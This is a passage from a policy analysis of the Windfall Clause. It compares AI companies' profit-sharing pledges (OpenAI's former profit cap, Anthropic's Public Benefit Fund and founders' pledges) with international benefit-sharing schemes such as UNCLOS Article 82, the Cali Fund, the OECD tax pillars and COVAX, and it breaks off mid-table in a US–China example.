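A court judgment achieves little if the company can ignore it. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that any company that owed large sums under the Clause would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. It could hire better lawyers than anyone else, or bribe and threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor part ownership of the company from the start. The last suggestion seems the most useful, because it is harder to take shares from an owner than to withhold a payment.

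O'Keefe and colleagues would also give the distributor access to any AI that might help the company win the case. But if the distributor prepared its case on the company's servers, it would be showing its arguments to its opponent. It would need a copy of the model on its own computers, or a rival company's model of similar quality. This is easier than O'Keefe and colleagues might have expected, as long as the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading ones.

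At the windfall threshold, a company would earn about $1.26 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of what the US federal government collects. It could outspend any distributor, but it would still need courts to protect its property and make its customers pay. It seems more likely to lobby for a change in the law than to openly defy a judge. If its AI gave it military power or control over essential services, it might not need the courts. No contract wording can solve that problem, and O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that it can.

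### When rivals sign together

If AI companies signed the Clause together, they would solve some of its problems, but antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. O'Keefe and colleagues thought joint giving could be lawful. In the 1960s and 1970s, leading American companies formed an informal "5 percent club" whose members gave that share of their pre-tax earnings to charity. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, has also accepted that companies can cooperate on social causes without harming competition.

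A recent lawsuit tests how far rivals can legally cooperate. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against agreements that restrain competition. They want an injunction and three times their losses.

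The subscribers' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown that the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety talks. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The subscribers treat Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

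News outlets had reported no ruling by early December. In another case, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, a federal judge in California dismissed an antitrust claim by AI users. They alleged that Microsoft insisted that OpenAI use only its cloud, so the dismissal is weak evidence of how a court would rule on an agreement among rivals.

The Clause would be easier to defend than a slowdown. It doesn't limit what companies may sell, and it gives them little reason to raise prices, because a company that keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar of profit makes the most money at the same price as one that keeps the whole dollar. But one of the main arguments for the Clause is that sharing the profits would make companies race less. If executives gave that as their reason for signing, customers could quote them in court, as the subscribers quoted Amodei.

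The distributor could reduce this risk by publishing a standard contract that each company signed separately, without discussing prices, products or the pace of development with its rivals. The companies would then have to give up the condition that nobody is bound until everyone has signed. To keep it, they might be wise to ask for an antitrust exemption first. The subscribers accept that companies may ask for one. But according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), President Trump has rejected the industry's calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", so his administration may not be eager to help.

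## What AI companies have promised and what became of it

No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause as O'Keefe and colleagues designed it. There is no public register of signatories, so the evidence is indirect. In October 2026, Pollard and Grantham-Philips reviewed the leading AI companies' plans for sharing their wealth and described a fund, some pledges of shares and several policy proposals, but no contract that gave an outside body a claim on future profits. A secret contract is possible but unlikely, because companies would sign mainly for the goodwill, and a listed company would have to tell its investors about such a large potential debt.

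Companies have made other promises, though. OpenAI's limit on its investors' returns resembled the Clause closely enough to show how such a promise can fail.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed far more money than donors would give, so it set up a company that could take investment but limited what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later rounds. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

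OpenAI's cap on investors' profits was close to Bostrom's original idea of letting shareholders keep profits up to a very high ceiling. The main difference is that OpenAI's ceiling depended on how much each investor had put in, not on the size of the world economy.

OpenAI reportedly began to loosen the cap long before removing it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would pass 600 times by 2035 and 3,800 times by 2045.

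In May 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would switch to ordinary shares with no cap on investors' returns. He argued that a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. OpenAI also needed the money from investors, who had agreed to a funding round of up to $40 billion but could cut it to $20 billion if the company didn't restructure by the end of the year.

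Altman's argument is only partly convincing. If competition prevented enormous profits, the 100-fold cap would rarely take effect, so investors would have had little reason to care about it. But later investors had lower caps, which they might have reached with very good but not enormous profits.

Lévesque sees the same pressure across the industry. AI companies need so much capital to train and run their systems that it is unclear whether any of them has the right incentives to put its public mission first.

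OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The foundation still appoints the company's directors.

### Who gains under each rule

Suppose investors had put $10 billion into OpenAI under the 100-fold cap and had the right to be paid first. They could receive at most $1 trillion in total. The table compares this with the 2025 arrangement, leaving out the warrant and assuming that the foundation's stake stays at 26%.

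| Total paid out over the company's life | Nonprofit under the cap | Nonprofit with 26% of shares | Investors under the cap | Other shareholders since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion | $1 trillion | $740 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $1 trillion | $3.7 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion | $1 trillion | $14.8 trillion |

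In this example, the nonprofit does better with shares if the company pays out less than about $1.35 trillion in total. Above that, it does better with the cap, and the gap soon becomes very large. The restructuring gave the nonprofit a much better deal if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but a much worse one if OpenAI earns the kind of windfall the cap was meant for.

The warrant might recover some of the difference. A tenfold rise over 15 years is growth of about 17% a year, which is fast but not absurd for this company. When OpenAI announced the restructuring, it didn't say how many shares the warrant covers. To match the cap in the last row, though, the foundation would have to end up with 95% of the company, which no investor would have agreed to.

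The new arrangement has a large practical advantage because the foundation can spend money now, whereas under the cap it might have waited decades to receive any excess profit. The foundation has promised $25 billion for health research and protection against AI's risks, with no deadline, and in 2026 it committed $1 billion to expand its grantmaking.

### The legal challenges

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders and early donors, sued in 2024, accusing its leaders of abandoning the charitable purpose he had given money for. In March 2025 a federal judge in California refused to block the restructuring while the case went on. OpenAI completed it before the trial, which was scheduled for spring 2026.

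The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more power over the outcome, since they supervise the nonprofit. Charities, unions and former employees urged them to protect its assets. Both officials allowed the restructuring after OpenAI accepted conditions, including that the nonprofit would keep control and that a safety committee could halt the release of a model. Neither insisted on keeping the cap. The people who might have received the excess profits, most of them outside the United States, had no part in these negotiations and no obvious way to sue.

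### An offer to the US government

In mid-2026 OpenAI started to discuss a very different way of sharing its wealth, by giving the US government a 5% stake in the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) describes early talks, held as political pressure on the company grew. Decrypt's *OpenAI Offers US Government a $42 Billion Slice of Itself* (2026) puts the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Altman took the idea to President Trump and the commerce and treasury secretaries, and wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to contribute similar stakes.

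The talks came after a month in which the government repeatedly intervened in AI releases. According to Decrypt, OpenAI's rollout of GPT-5.6 was delayed, and Anthropic's best models came under a temporary export ban. O'Keefe and colleagues had expected companies to share profits partly to protect themselves from governments, and the talks look like an example. But the protection comes from the home state, so the home state would receive the shares. By October Trump still hadn't committed himself.

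### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is the largest of the recent company commitments. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced on October 18 that 5% of the company's shares would go to the fund if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. The money might go to established nonprofits or directly to "specific populations". The announcement gives AI's harm to workers as an example of a problem the fund could address. The fund may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations.

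The rising stake is the part most like the Clause, because a more successful company would give a larger share. The size of that share depends on what "every 50% increase" means. If Anthropic's value rose tenfold and each step was half the baseline value, there would be 18 steps, and the fund could own 41% of the company. If each step was 50% above the last, there would be five steps, and the fund could own 15%. The board could decide to add nothing in either case.

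Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a limited liability company. This matters more than the percentage, because a company still effectively owns the shares it transfers to its own subsidiary. The other shareholders lose nothing until the fund sells the shares or gives them away. A distributor under the Clause would be a separate body with its own claim to the money.

Anthropic chose an LLC over a charity so that it could switch between different forms of giving. The accounting professor Brian Mittendorf told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that an LLC can make payments to individuals that a charity couldn't. That is an advantage if the fund ever sends cash to people who have lost their jobs. But he also sees a "gray area", because it is harder to tell how the public benefits when a company isn't making ordinary charitable gifts.

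An LLC also has no minimum payout and discloses less than a private foundation. American private foundations must distribute at least 5% of their endowment each year, which would be about $3.7 billion for this fund at its late-November value. But Anthropic gets no tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity, so it has some reason to pass them on.

Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported that Mittendorf saw the announcement as an intention to act later rather than an act in itself. The AI researcher Gary Marcus was harsher, accusing Anthropic of "playing games" and of seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but wanted to see what happened before getting excited.

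Anthropic's stock market filing on October 26 showed that it had contributed 846.8 million shares to the fund. The company went public in November at $83 a share. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the fund's stake at about $74 billion on November 23. If the baseline is the $83 offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the board could first add to the fund once the share price reached about $124.50. Anthropic has promised more detail on how it will govern the fund but hasn't said when payouts will start.

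### The founders' 80%

Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Dario Amodei explained the pledge in a January 2026 essay, where he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. At the offer price a month later, the pledged shares were worth $112 billion, considerably more than the company's own fund.

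The pledge is also the easiest of these promises to break. The stock market filing describes it as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They also can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering.

The founders' pledge responds to Amodei's worry about concentrated wealth. Giving their shares away would spread the money but reduce the founders' power very little. A special share gives them 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and Sataua found that a founder could give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how to cast that vote.

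About half of Anthropic's staff have also pledged shares through a giving programme in which the company adds one or three shares for each one pledged. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, the staff pledges were worth $23 billion and the matching shares $53 billion.

Anthropic has said that roughly 20% of its shares will serve the "public good". That figure seems to include the founders' pledges of 80% of their holdings, which come to about 8% of the company. The fund holds another 5%, and the staff pledges and matching shares add nearly 5%, for a total of around 18%. If the founders changed their minds, less than 10% would be left.

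### Would any of it go abroad?

These plans do not require Anthropic, its founders or its staff to give money to people outside the United States. The early signs are mixed. Anthropic has pledged $50 million, separately from the fund, to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first grants went to food banks, a shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one co-founder would donate to Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for American children.

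Many people connected to Anthropic care about global poverty. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder started by an early Anthropic investor and his wife, raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July because it expected much more money for such work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has invested in supplying more of the $15 phones that recipients need to get their payments. A farmer in Malawi may well receive something from Anthropic's shareholders before she receives anything from an American tax on AI, but she has no right to the shareholders' money.

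### The other large companies

Pollard and Grantham-Philips described no plan by Google, Meta or Microsoft to share AI profits. But each company or its founder has made a broader promise, and at today's profits some of these promises would pay out more than the Windfall Clause would.

When Google went public in 2004, its founders said they intended to give about 1% of its equity and profits to good causes "in some form". One percent of Alphabet's recent operating income would be about $1.6 billion a year, while the company would owe $360 million under the Clause's illustrative brackets. In 2025 Microsoft promised $4 billion in cash and technology over five years, mainly for AI education and training. That is about $800 million a year, eight times what it would have owed under the Clause on its fiscal 2025 profits. However, part of the pledge is Microsoft's own products, which cost the company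 less than their list price.

Meta's nearest equivalent is a personal pledge that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan made in 2015 to give 99% of their Facebook shares over their lifetimes, through an LLC they control. They have since moved most of the LLC's work into biomedical science.

Elon Musk's promise of SpaceX shares covers only children in America. His AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, started in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC later found that xAI had given up that status by May 2024.

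### How the pledges compare with the Clause

| | Windfall Clause | OpenAI's cap (2019–2025) | OpenAI Foundation's shares | Anthropic's fund | Anthropic founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes, by contract | Yes, on investors | The foundation owns them | No known outside claim | No |
| Trigger | Profits above 0.1% of GWP | An investor reaches the limit | None; the warrant needs a tenfold price rise | None for the first 5%; then a higher company value | None |
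| Size | 1% to 50% of each extra dollar of profit | Everything above the limit | About 26% of the company in 2025 | 5% of shares, about $74 billion | 80% of their shares, about $112 billion |
| Recipients | Chosen by the distributor | The nonprofit | Chosen by the foundation | Undecided | Undecided |
| People abroad | Included by design | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Who can change it | Company and distributor together | OpenAI, its nonprofit and investors | The foundation, under state supervision | Anthropic | Each founder |

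Ignoring taxes, a 5% stake in Anthropic gives its owner a claim to more of the company's profits than the Windfall Clause would take, until those profits reach about 1.3% of gross world product, or $1.6 trillion a year. Above that, the Clause would take more. The stake also has value today, whereas the Clause would pay nothing while Anthropic was making a loss.

The best case for the companies' approach is that a share of an existing company can finance clinics in 2027, and people who need help soon should probably prefer that to a contract about profits in 2060. The case would be much stronger if the shares belonged to someone else. Anthropic could transfer the shares to an independent trust with a duty to use them to help people everywhere, and still keep the flexibility it wants.

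Anthropic has one unusual safeguard, its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and generally elect a majority of its board. A board chosen this way may be less tempted to take the money back. But the trustees' job is to help the company balance all its goals, and a board that badly needed money for computing power could reasonably decide that the company's mission came first.

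### How long the promises have lasted

OpenAI's profit cap lasted about six and a half years, and xAI was a public benefit corporation for little more than a year. In the 2020 report's example, a signatory would have to keep its promise for 41 years before making its first large payment.

The ages of Google's promise (22 years) and Zuckerberg's (11 years) are less encouraging than they look, because both promises leave so much open that it is hard to say what would count as breaking them. Wealthy donors can also leave most of a pledge unpaid for decades without abandoning it. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

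These are only a few cases, and none of the companies had signed a contract with an independent distributor. OpenAI came closest, because its cap had a specific beneficiary, the nonprofit that controlled the company. The nonprofit was entitled to the profits above the cap, yet it agreed to give up the cap in exchange for shares while the company was still losing money. Its directors also ran the business that needed the investors. A distributor under the Clause could make the same kind of trade if its managers depended on the signatory, or if they preferred $130 billion now to a small chance of trillions later.

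## What earlier schemes for sharing gains between countries delivered

AI companies' promises are too recent to show what happens when a very large payment comes due. Governments have tried to share gains between countries for much longer, and have sometimes agreed on the shares before anyone had earned anything.

### Oil beyond 200 nautical miles

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, lets a coastal state exploit the seabed up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) from its shore, and beyond that if its continental shelf extends farther. Article 82 was part of a bargain in which other countries accepted claims to the shelf beyond 200 nautical miles, and the states with broad shelves agreed to pay for exploiting it.

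*Article 82*, a page on the UNCLOS Debate website, sets out the payments. A state owes nothing for the first five years of production at a site, then 1% of the value of production in the sixth year. The rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth year, and it stays there. A developing country that is a net importer of a mineral doesn't have to pay on it. The money goes to the International Seabed Authority, which must divide it fairly among the treaty's members. The Authority must also consider developing countries' needs, especially those of the poorest and the landlocked, according to the treaty text quoted in the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *United Nations convention on the law of the sea*.

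A site that produced $1 billion of oil a year for 20 years would cost its state $840 million, or 4.2% of the total value. But UNCLOS Debate's *Revenue sharing agreements in UNCLOS are not a reason to reject the treaty* points out that the five years without payments are typically the most productive. If production fell by 10% a year, the state would pay only about 2.5% of the total value.

No country appears to have paid anything, because nobody has yet produced oil or gas commercially that far out. Canada may be the first to pay, because the Norwegian company Equinor plans to develop the Bay du Nord field, about 500 km off Newfoundland. If production starts in the early 2030s, Canada will owe its first 1% in the second half of that decade, more than fifty years after countries agreed on the rule.

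The early agreement settled the rates, which would probably be much harder once particular countries had found oil there. But the states that expected to pay did much to shape it. During the negotiations they narrowed the duty from the whole continental shelf to the part beyond 200 nautical miles, and negotiators consulted the American oil industry on the terms. Even so, the United States never joined the treaty. In UNCLOS Debate's *UNCLOS participation would require U.S. to transfer significant royalties*, opponents argue that the royalties could reach tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars over time. Supporters reply that the payments would be small next to the oil revenue.

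A workshop held by the International Seabed Authority drafted guidelines, a model agreement and recommendations for dividing payments made under Article 82, but nobody has had to use them. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories to make small payments early, partly to give the distributor a reason to set up its procedures. Article 82 shows what can happen without such early payments, since the Authority has gone four decades without any money to practise distributing.

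### A windfall function that governments deleted

The same treaty covers minerals on the deep seabed, which belongs to no country and which the treaty calls the common heritage of mankind. The negotiators wrote something very like a windfall function for these minerals. A mining company could choose to pay a small charge on production plus a share of its net proceeds that rose with its return on investment. In the first years of mining, the company would pay 35% of the proceeds up to a 10% return, 42.5% between a 10% and a 20% return, and 50% above that. In later years the top rate rose to 70%.

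The Reagan administration refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, mainly because of its seabed mining rules, and other industrial countries stayed out too. In 1994 governments rewrote the rules to bring them in, but the United States still didn't join. The new rules dropped the whole schedule of payments for mining companies, along with their duty to transfer technology, and kept only general principles for a new schedule. Nobody had mined the seabed commercially by then.

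The Authority's members have been trying to agree on new payments ever since. Jaeckel and colleagues (2016) judged that the mining regime was not yet ready to share its benefits effectively, and ten years later the rules are still unfinished. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention on the Law of the Sea* cites the delay as a reason not to join, since American companies would have to pay "an as yet undetermined percentage of royalties". In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law, outside the UN system.

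This suggests that agreeing early is not enough. The 1982 schedule was progressive and detailed, and governments wrote it well before there were any profits to share. But only a few rich countries had the technology to mine the deep seabed, so the countries likely to pay already knew it. They stayed out of the agreement until the others removed the terms they disliked. Most governments have a similarly clear idea of which countries will be home to the leading AI companies.

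A company that signed a Windfall Clause would have less room to do this, because it couldn't withdraw from the contract on its own. It could still refuse to sign until the terms were weakened.

### The Cali Fund

The Cali Fund is the closest existing parallel to a voluntary Windfall Clause. Companies use genetic data from plants, animals and microbes to develop medicines, cosmetics and crops, and they can get this data for free from public databases. In 2024 the members of the UN's biodiversity convention agreed that companies profiting from the data should contribute some of what they earn to the fund.

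According to the Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026), a company should pay if it exceeds two of three limits, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The fund asks for 1% of the company's profits or 0.1% of its revenue. It would ask a drug company with revenue of $10 billion and profits of $2 billion for $20 million or $10 million a year. At least half the money is for indigenous peoples and local communities, and the rest supports conservation in developing countries. The convention's list of sectors includes AI services related to genetic data, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute, so the fund already asks some AI companies to pay.

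The fund's designers had said it might raise $1 billion a year. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reported that it had received $7,085 by October 20, 2026, about twenty months after it opened. Britain's Prozomix gave $5,000, Belgium's E-BIOM gave $1,085, and Britain's TierraViva AI gave $1,000. Two other companies had pledged another $3,571.

The fund's 2025 accounts, from the UN office that administers the money, show one deposit of $1,000, interest of $7 and an administrative fee of $10 (MPTF Office, 2026). The deposit arrived on November 19, nine months after the launch, and the donor's chief executive called it an "ice-breaker" (Carbon Brief, *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*, 2025). The donor, TierraViva AI, did not owe the money because it was too small to meet the threshold, as it explained in a letter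 to the convention's secretariat (TierraViva AI, 2025).

The companies that could have filled the fund held back. Emails that Carbon Brief obtained under British freedom of information law show that AstraZeneca didn't take up a government department's offer to be a "frontrunner", and that GSK didn't confirm its position. Each company could owe tens of millions of pounds a year under the guidelines.

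Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. The convention invites governments to pass laws or offer incentives, but Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet knew of no country that had done so or was discussing it. Companies also want to know how the fund will use their money. They worry about paying twice, because a country with its own rules on genetic resources might not accept the certificate that contributors get.

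The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations, the drug industry's main global lobby, blames the fund's design. It says the fund overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how companies use data to discover medicines. The federation had also called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale, according to documents examined in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026). The worry that companies could pay twice is reasonable. But if design were the whole problem, one or two large companies might have paid a token amount to influence how the fund developed, and none did.

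Governments discussed the fund again in Armenia in October 2026, and Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that they approved all the major texts. The meeting president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, reaffirmed the rates and proposed a working group. It also set out how to divide the developing countries' half of any early payments: 20% equally among them, 10% by income and 70% by an index of their biodiversity. The fund could make these payments only after raising $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had in October.

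Most signatories to a Windfall Clause would owe nothing for years, whereas the Cali Fund seeks immediate payments from companies that are already profitable. The Cali Fund's failure is therefore strong evidence against relying on voluntary payments, but weaker evidence that companies would refuse to sign a promise that costs them almost nothing today. It doesn't show whether companies would keep a binding promise, because none made one. But it counts against the hope that goodwill alone would persuade them to sign, since drug companies also care about their reputations and the largest did not think goodwill was worth 1% of profits.

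### Moving taxing rights to where the customers are

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a two-part plan to change how they tax multinationals. They negotiated it through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

Pillar One would let a country tax part of a foreign company's profits if the company has customers there, even if it has no office there. It would cover groups with revenue above €20 billion and profits above 10% of revenue. A quarter of the profit above that 10% would become taxable in the countries where the group sells, in proportion to its sales in each.

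Microsoft made an operating profit of $129 billion on revenue of about $282 billion in fiscal 2025. Subtracting 10% of revenue, or $28 billion, leaves roughly $101 billion of profit, and a quarter of that is $25 billion. About half of Microsoft's sales are in the United States, so other countries could tax some $12.5 billion. At a 20% rate they would collect $2.5 billion, though adjustments in the real calculation would lower that amount. By comparison, Microsoft would have owed about $100 million under the Clause's illustrative brackets. Most of the tax would go to rich countries with many Microsoft customers, and very little would go to Malawi.

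The US Treasury would bear most of this cost, because the United States would have to give Microsoft relief for the tax it paid elsewhere. That made American consent hard to get, and the plan couldn't start without it. At least 30 countries have to ratify the treaty, and together they must host the headquarters of 60% of the largest groups it covers. The United States hosts almost half. Negotiators published the text in October 2023 and missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it. No country has collected anything under Pillar One. Several have instead kept or introduced their own taxes on digital companies, despite American threats of retaliation.

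### The minimum tax and its American exemption

Pillar Two has gone much further. It sets a minimum tax of 15% in each country where a large multinational operates, for groups with revenue of at least €750 million. The extra tax due is:

(15% − the rate the group already pays in that country) × (its profit there − an allowance for staff and buildings)

If a group pays 5% tax on $100 million of profit and has a $10 million allowance, the extra tax is 10% of $90 million, or $9 million. The country where the group made the profit can collect this first. If that country doesn't, the parent company's home country can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

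Dozens of countries have charged the tax since 2024, but the United States objected to any other country taxing profits that American companies earned outside its borders. In June 2025, after Congress had considered a retaliatory tax on foreign investors, the G7 agreed to exempt corporate groups with American parent companies from the second and third of these ways of collecting. The 147 members of the OECD's wider tax forum approved the details on January 5, 2026. The official reason, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits heavily enough. But the American minimum tax on foreign profits applies to a company's combined foreign profits, so the company can partly offset low-taxed profits in one country with high taxes in another.

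The exemption is open to any country that has suitable taxes on domestic and worldwide income, enacted before 2026, and gives its companies credit for minimum taxes they pay abroad, according to Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax*. The accounting network RSM noted that only the United States met these conditions on the day of the announcement. In return, other countries got a renewed commitment that the place where a company makes its profit may tax that profit first, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* explains.

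This is a real concession. A country where an American AI company reports large profits can still raise the tax on them to 15%. But the companies report most of their foreign profits in countries such as Ireland, and a country where people only buy subscriptions has no local profit to tax. RegFollower, a tax news service, reports that critics say the exemption will keep costing countries billions in revenue and shift the push for reform to the UN.

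### The UN tax talks

The UN talks give developing countries more say than the OECD did. The General Assembly approved the terms for the talks in December 2024 by 119 votes to 9, with the United States voting against. American delegates walked out in February 2025 and invited others to follow, but none did.

The UN is negotiating a framework tax treaty with two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services, including digital ones, and one on tax disputes (Bajpai, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, 2026). Negotiators are meeting in Nairobi until December 10, 2026, have three more sessions in 2027, and are due to send final texts to the General Assembly that September. In August they reached line-by-line drafting, an important procedural gain for African governments according to Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026). They left open who may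 tax what and how much authority the OECD keeps. The revised draft of November 16 still leaves several of the most important questions unresolved, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*.

The services protocol could matter more for AI than Pillar One, because it might work without the United States. If Kenya taxed what its businesses pay to a foreign AI company, it could collect the tax from those businesses without knowing the AI company's profits or getting help from that company's home country. As with a value-added tax, though, local customers would probably bear much of the cost, and countries that have tax treaties with the United States might have to renegotiate them first.

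### Vaccines in the pandemic

COVAX shared scarce COVID-19 vaccines rather than money. The World Health Organization set it up in 2020 with Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, and CEPI, which funds vaccine development. Nobody yet knew which vaccines would work, so richer countries could buy doses through a common pool as insurance. Donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer economies. COVAX planned to supply 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and to offer every country enough for 20% of its people before any country received more.

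The case for joining COVAX, the pool for buying vaccines, was very close to the argument that people should agree to share before they know who will win. It failed with the richest countries because they could afford better insurance, in the form of their own contracts with half a dozen manufacturers. By the end of 2020, rich countries had reserved more than half of the early supply of the leading vaccines. Many of them also gave money to COVAX, which then had to wait behind them for doses.

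COVAX relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, as infections surged at home, India's government halted most vaccine exports. COVAX had expected about 90 million doses from Serum in March and April, but Serum's shipments to COVAX didn't resume until November. COVAX had a contract and Serum was willing to sell, but neither could overrule the government. A government could likewise stop an AI company from honoring a distributor's valid claim.

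Rich countries promised to donate their spare doses, but many donated them late. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly because the doses were about to expire. COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022, so it reached about half its target on time. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines would have prevented about 45% more deaths in low-income countries during their first year if every country had reached the 20% target.

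COVAX was still by far the most generous of these schemes. Donors gave it around $12 billion with no legal obligation to do so. They gave money fairly readily but shared doses mostly after vaccinating their own people. If computing power is as scarce during an AI boom as vaccines were in 2021, a poor country might receive windfall money and be unable to buy any.

### What went with payment

| Scheme | Is payment compulsory? | What the payer gets | Result by December 2026 |
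|---|---|---|---|
| Article 82 | Yes, for members of the treaty | Rights to the outer shelf | Nothing paid; no production |
| Seabed mining | Yes, but at no agreed rate | The right to mine | Nothing to share |
| Cali Fund | No | A certificate of uncertain value | $7,085 by October |
| Pillar One | Yes, once enough countries ratify | Fewer separate digital taxes | Not in force |
| Pillar Two | Yes, where countries have enacted it | Nothing specific | In force in dozens of countries; American groups partly exempt |
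| COVAX | No | Doses, for countries that bought through it | Nearly 2 billion doses, about half of them late |

Compulsory schemes seem to have worked where governments could collect the money without anyone else's permission. The part of Pillar Two that survived for American companies lets a country tax the profits they report on its territory. The airline ticket charge that finances Unitaid is similar, since governments collect it from passengers at their own airports. Pillar One would also have been compulsory, but only once the largest payer's home country had agreed to it.

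A scheme that relies on a few payers or suppliers is easier to run but also easier to block. The United States could stop Pillar One because so many of the companies it would have taxed were American, and India could hold up COVAX because the factory it relied on was in India. AI profits are at least as concentrated, so a scheme to share them could be blocked in the same way.

Low rates alone achieved little. The Cali Fund's suggested contribution is 1% of profits, but the fund receives almost nothing. The low rates in Article 82 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea were not enough to persuade the United States to join the treaty.

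Schemes look more promising when payers get something in return. The World Health Organization runs one for pandemic flu, in which manufacturers that use its network's virus samples together contribute about $28 million a year. They need the samples to make vaccines. By contrast, the companies that the Cali Fund asks to pay can download the genetic data whether or not they contribute.

These cases can't support a firm rule, because the schemes that delivered something differ from the others in several ways at once and it is impossible to say which feature mattered most. No payment has fallen due under Article 82, so it hasn't really failed. COVAX was a response to an emergency that frightened donors as well as recipients, and it is unclear whether AI will frighten them in the same way. None of the schemes involved a company signing a binding contract to give away part of its future profits,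 which is what the Windfall Clause proposes.

Still, the evidence on what contributors get in return suggests a change to the Clause. A signatory now gets mainly goodwill. It might value a certificate that counted its payments towards any later tax on AI profits, which would also address the Cali Fund contributors' worry about paying twice. The distributor couldn't issue such a certificate alone, because it would be worthless unless the government that taxed the signatory agreed to honour it.

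## Obstacles in the United States and China

For the leading AI companies, the US or Chinese government would have to honour such a certificate. Either government could also tax a signatory's payments, redirect them to its own citizens or forbid them. Each has a reason to wait for the other, because a country that lets large AI profits go abroad while its rival keeps its own may fall behind.

### Why each might wait for the other

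Suppose one American company and one Chinese company each owe $100 billion a year to people in other countries, and each government decides whether to allow its company's payment. Suppose also that every $100 billion paid abroad is worth $60 billion to each of the two countries, whichever one it came from, because when the rest of the world is richer and more stable, they sell more abroad and face fewer problems from it. The numbers are invented, and the table gives each country's net gain in billions of dollars, with the United States first.

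| | China lets its company pay | China keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| US lets its company pay | 20, 20 | −40, 60 |
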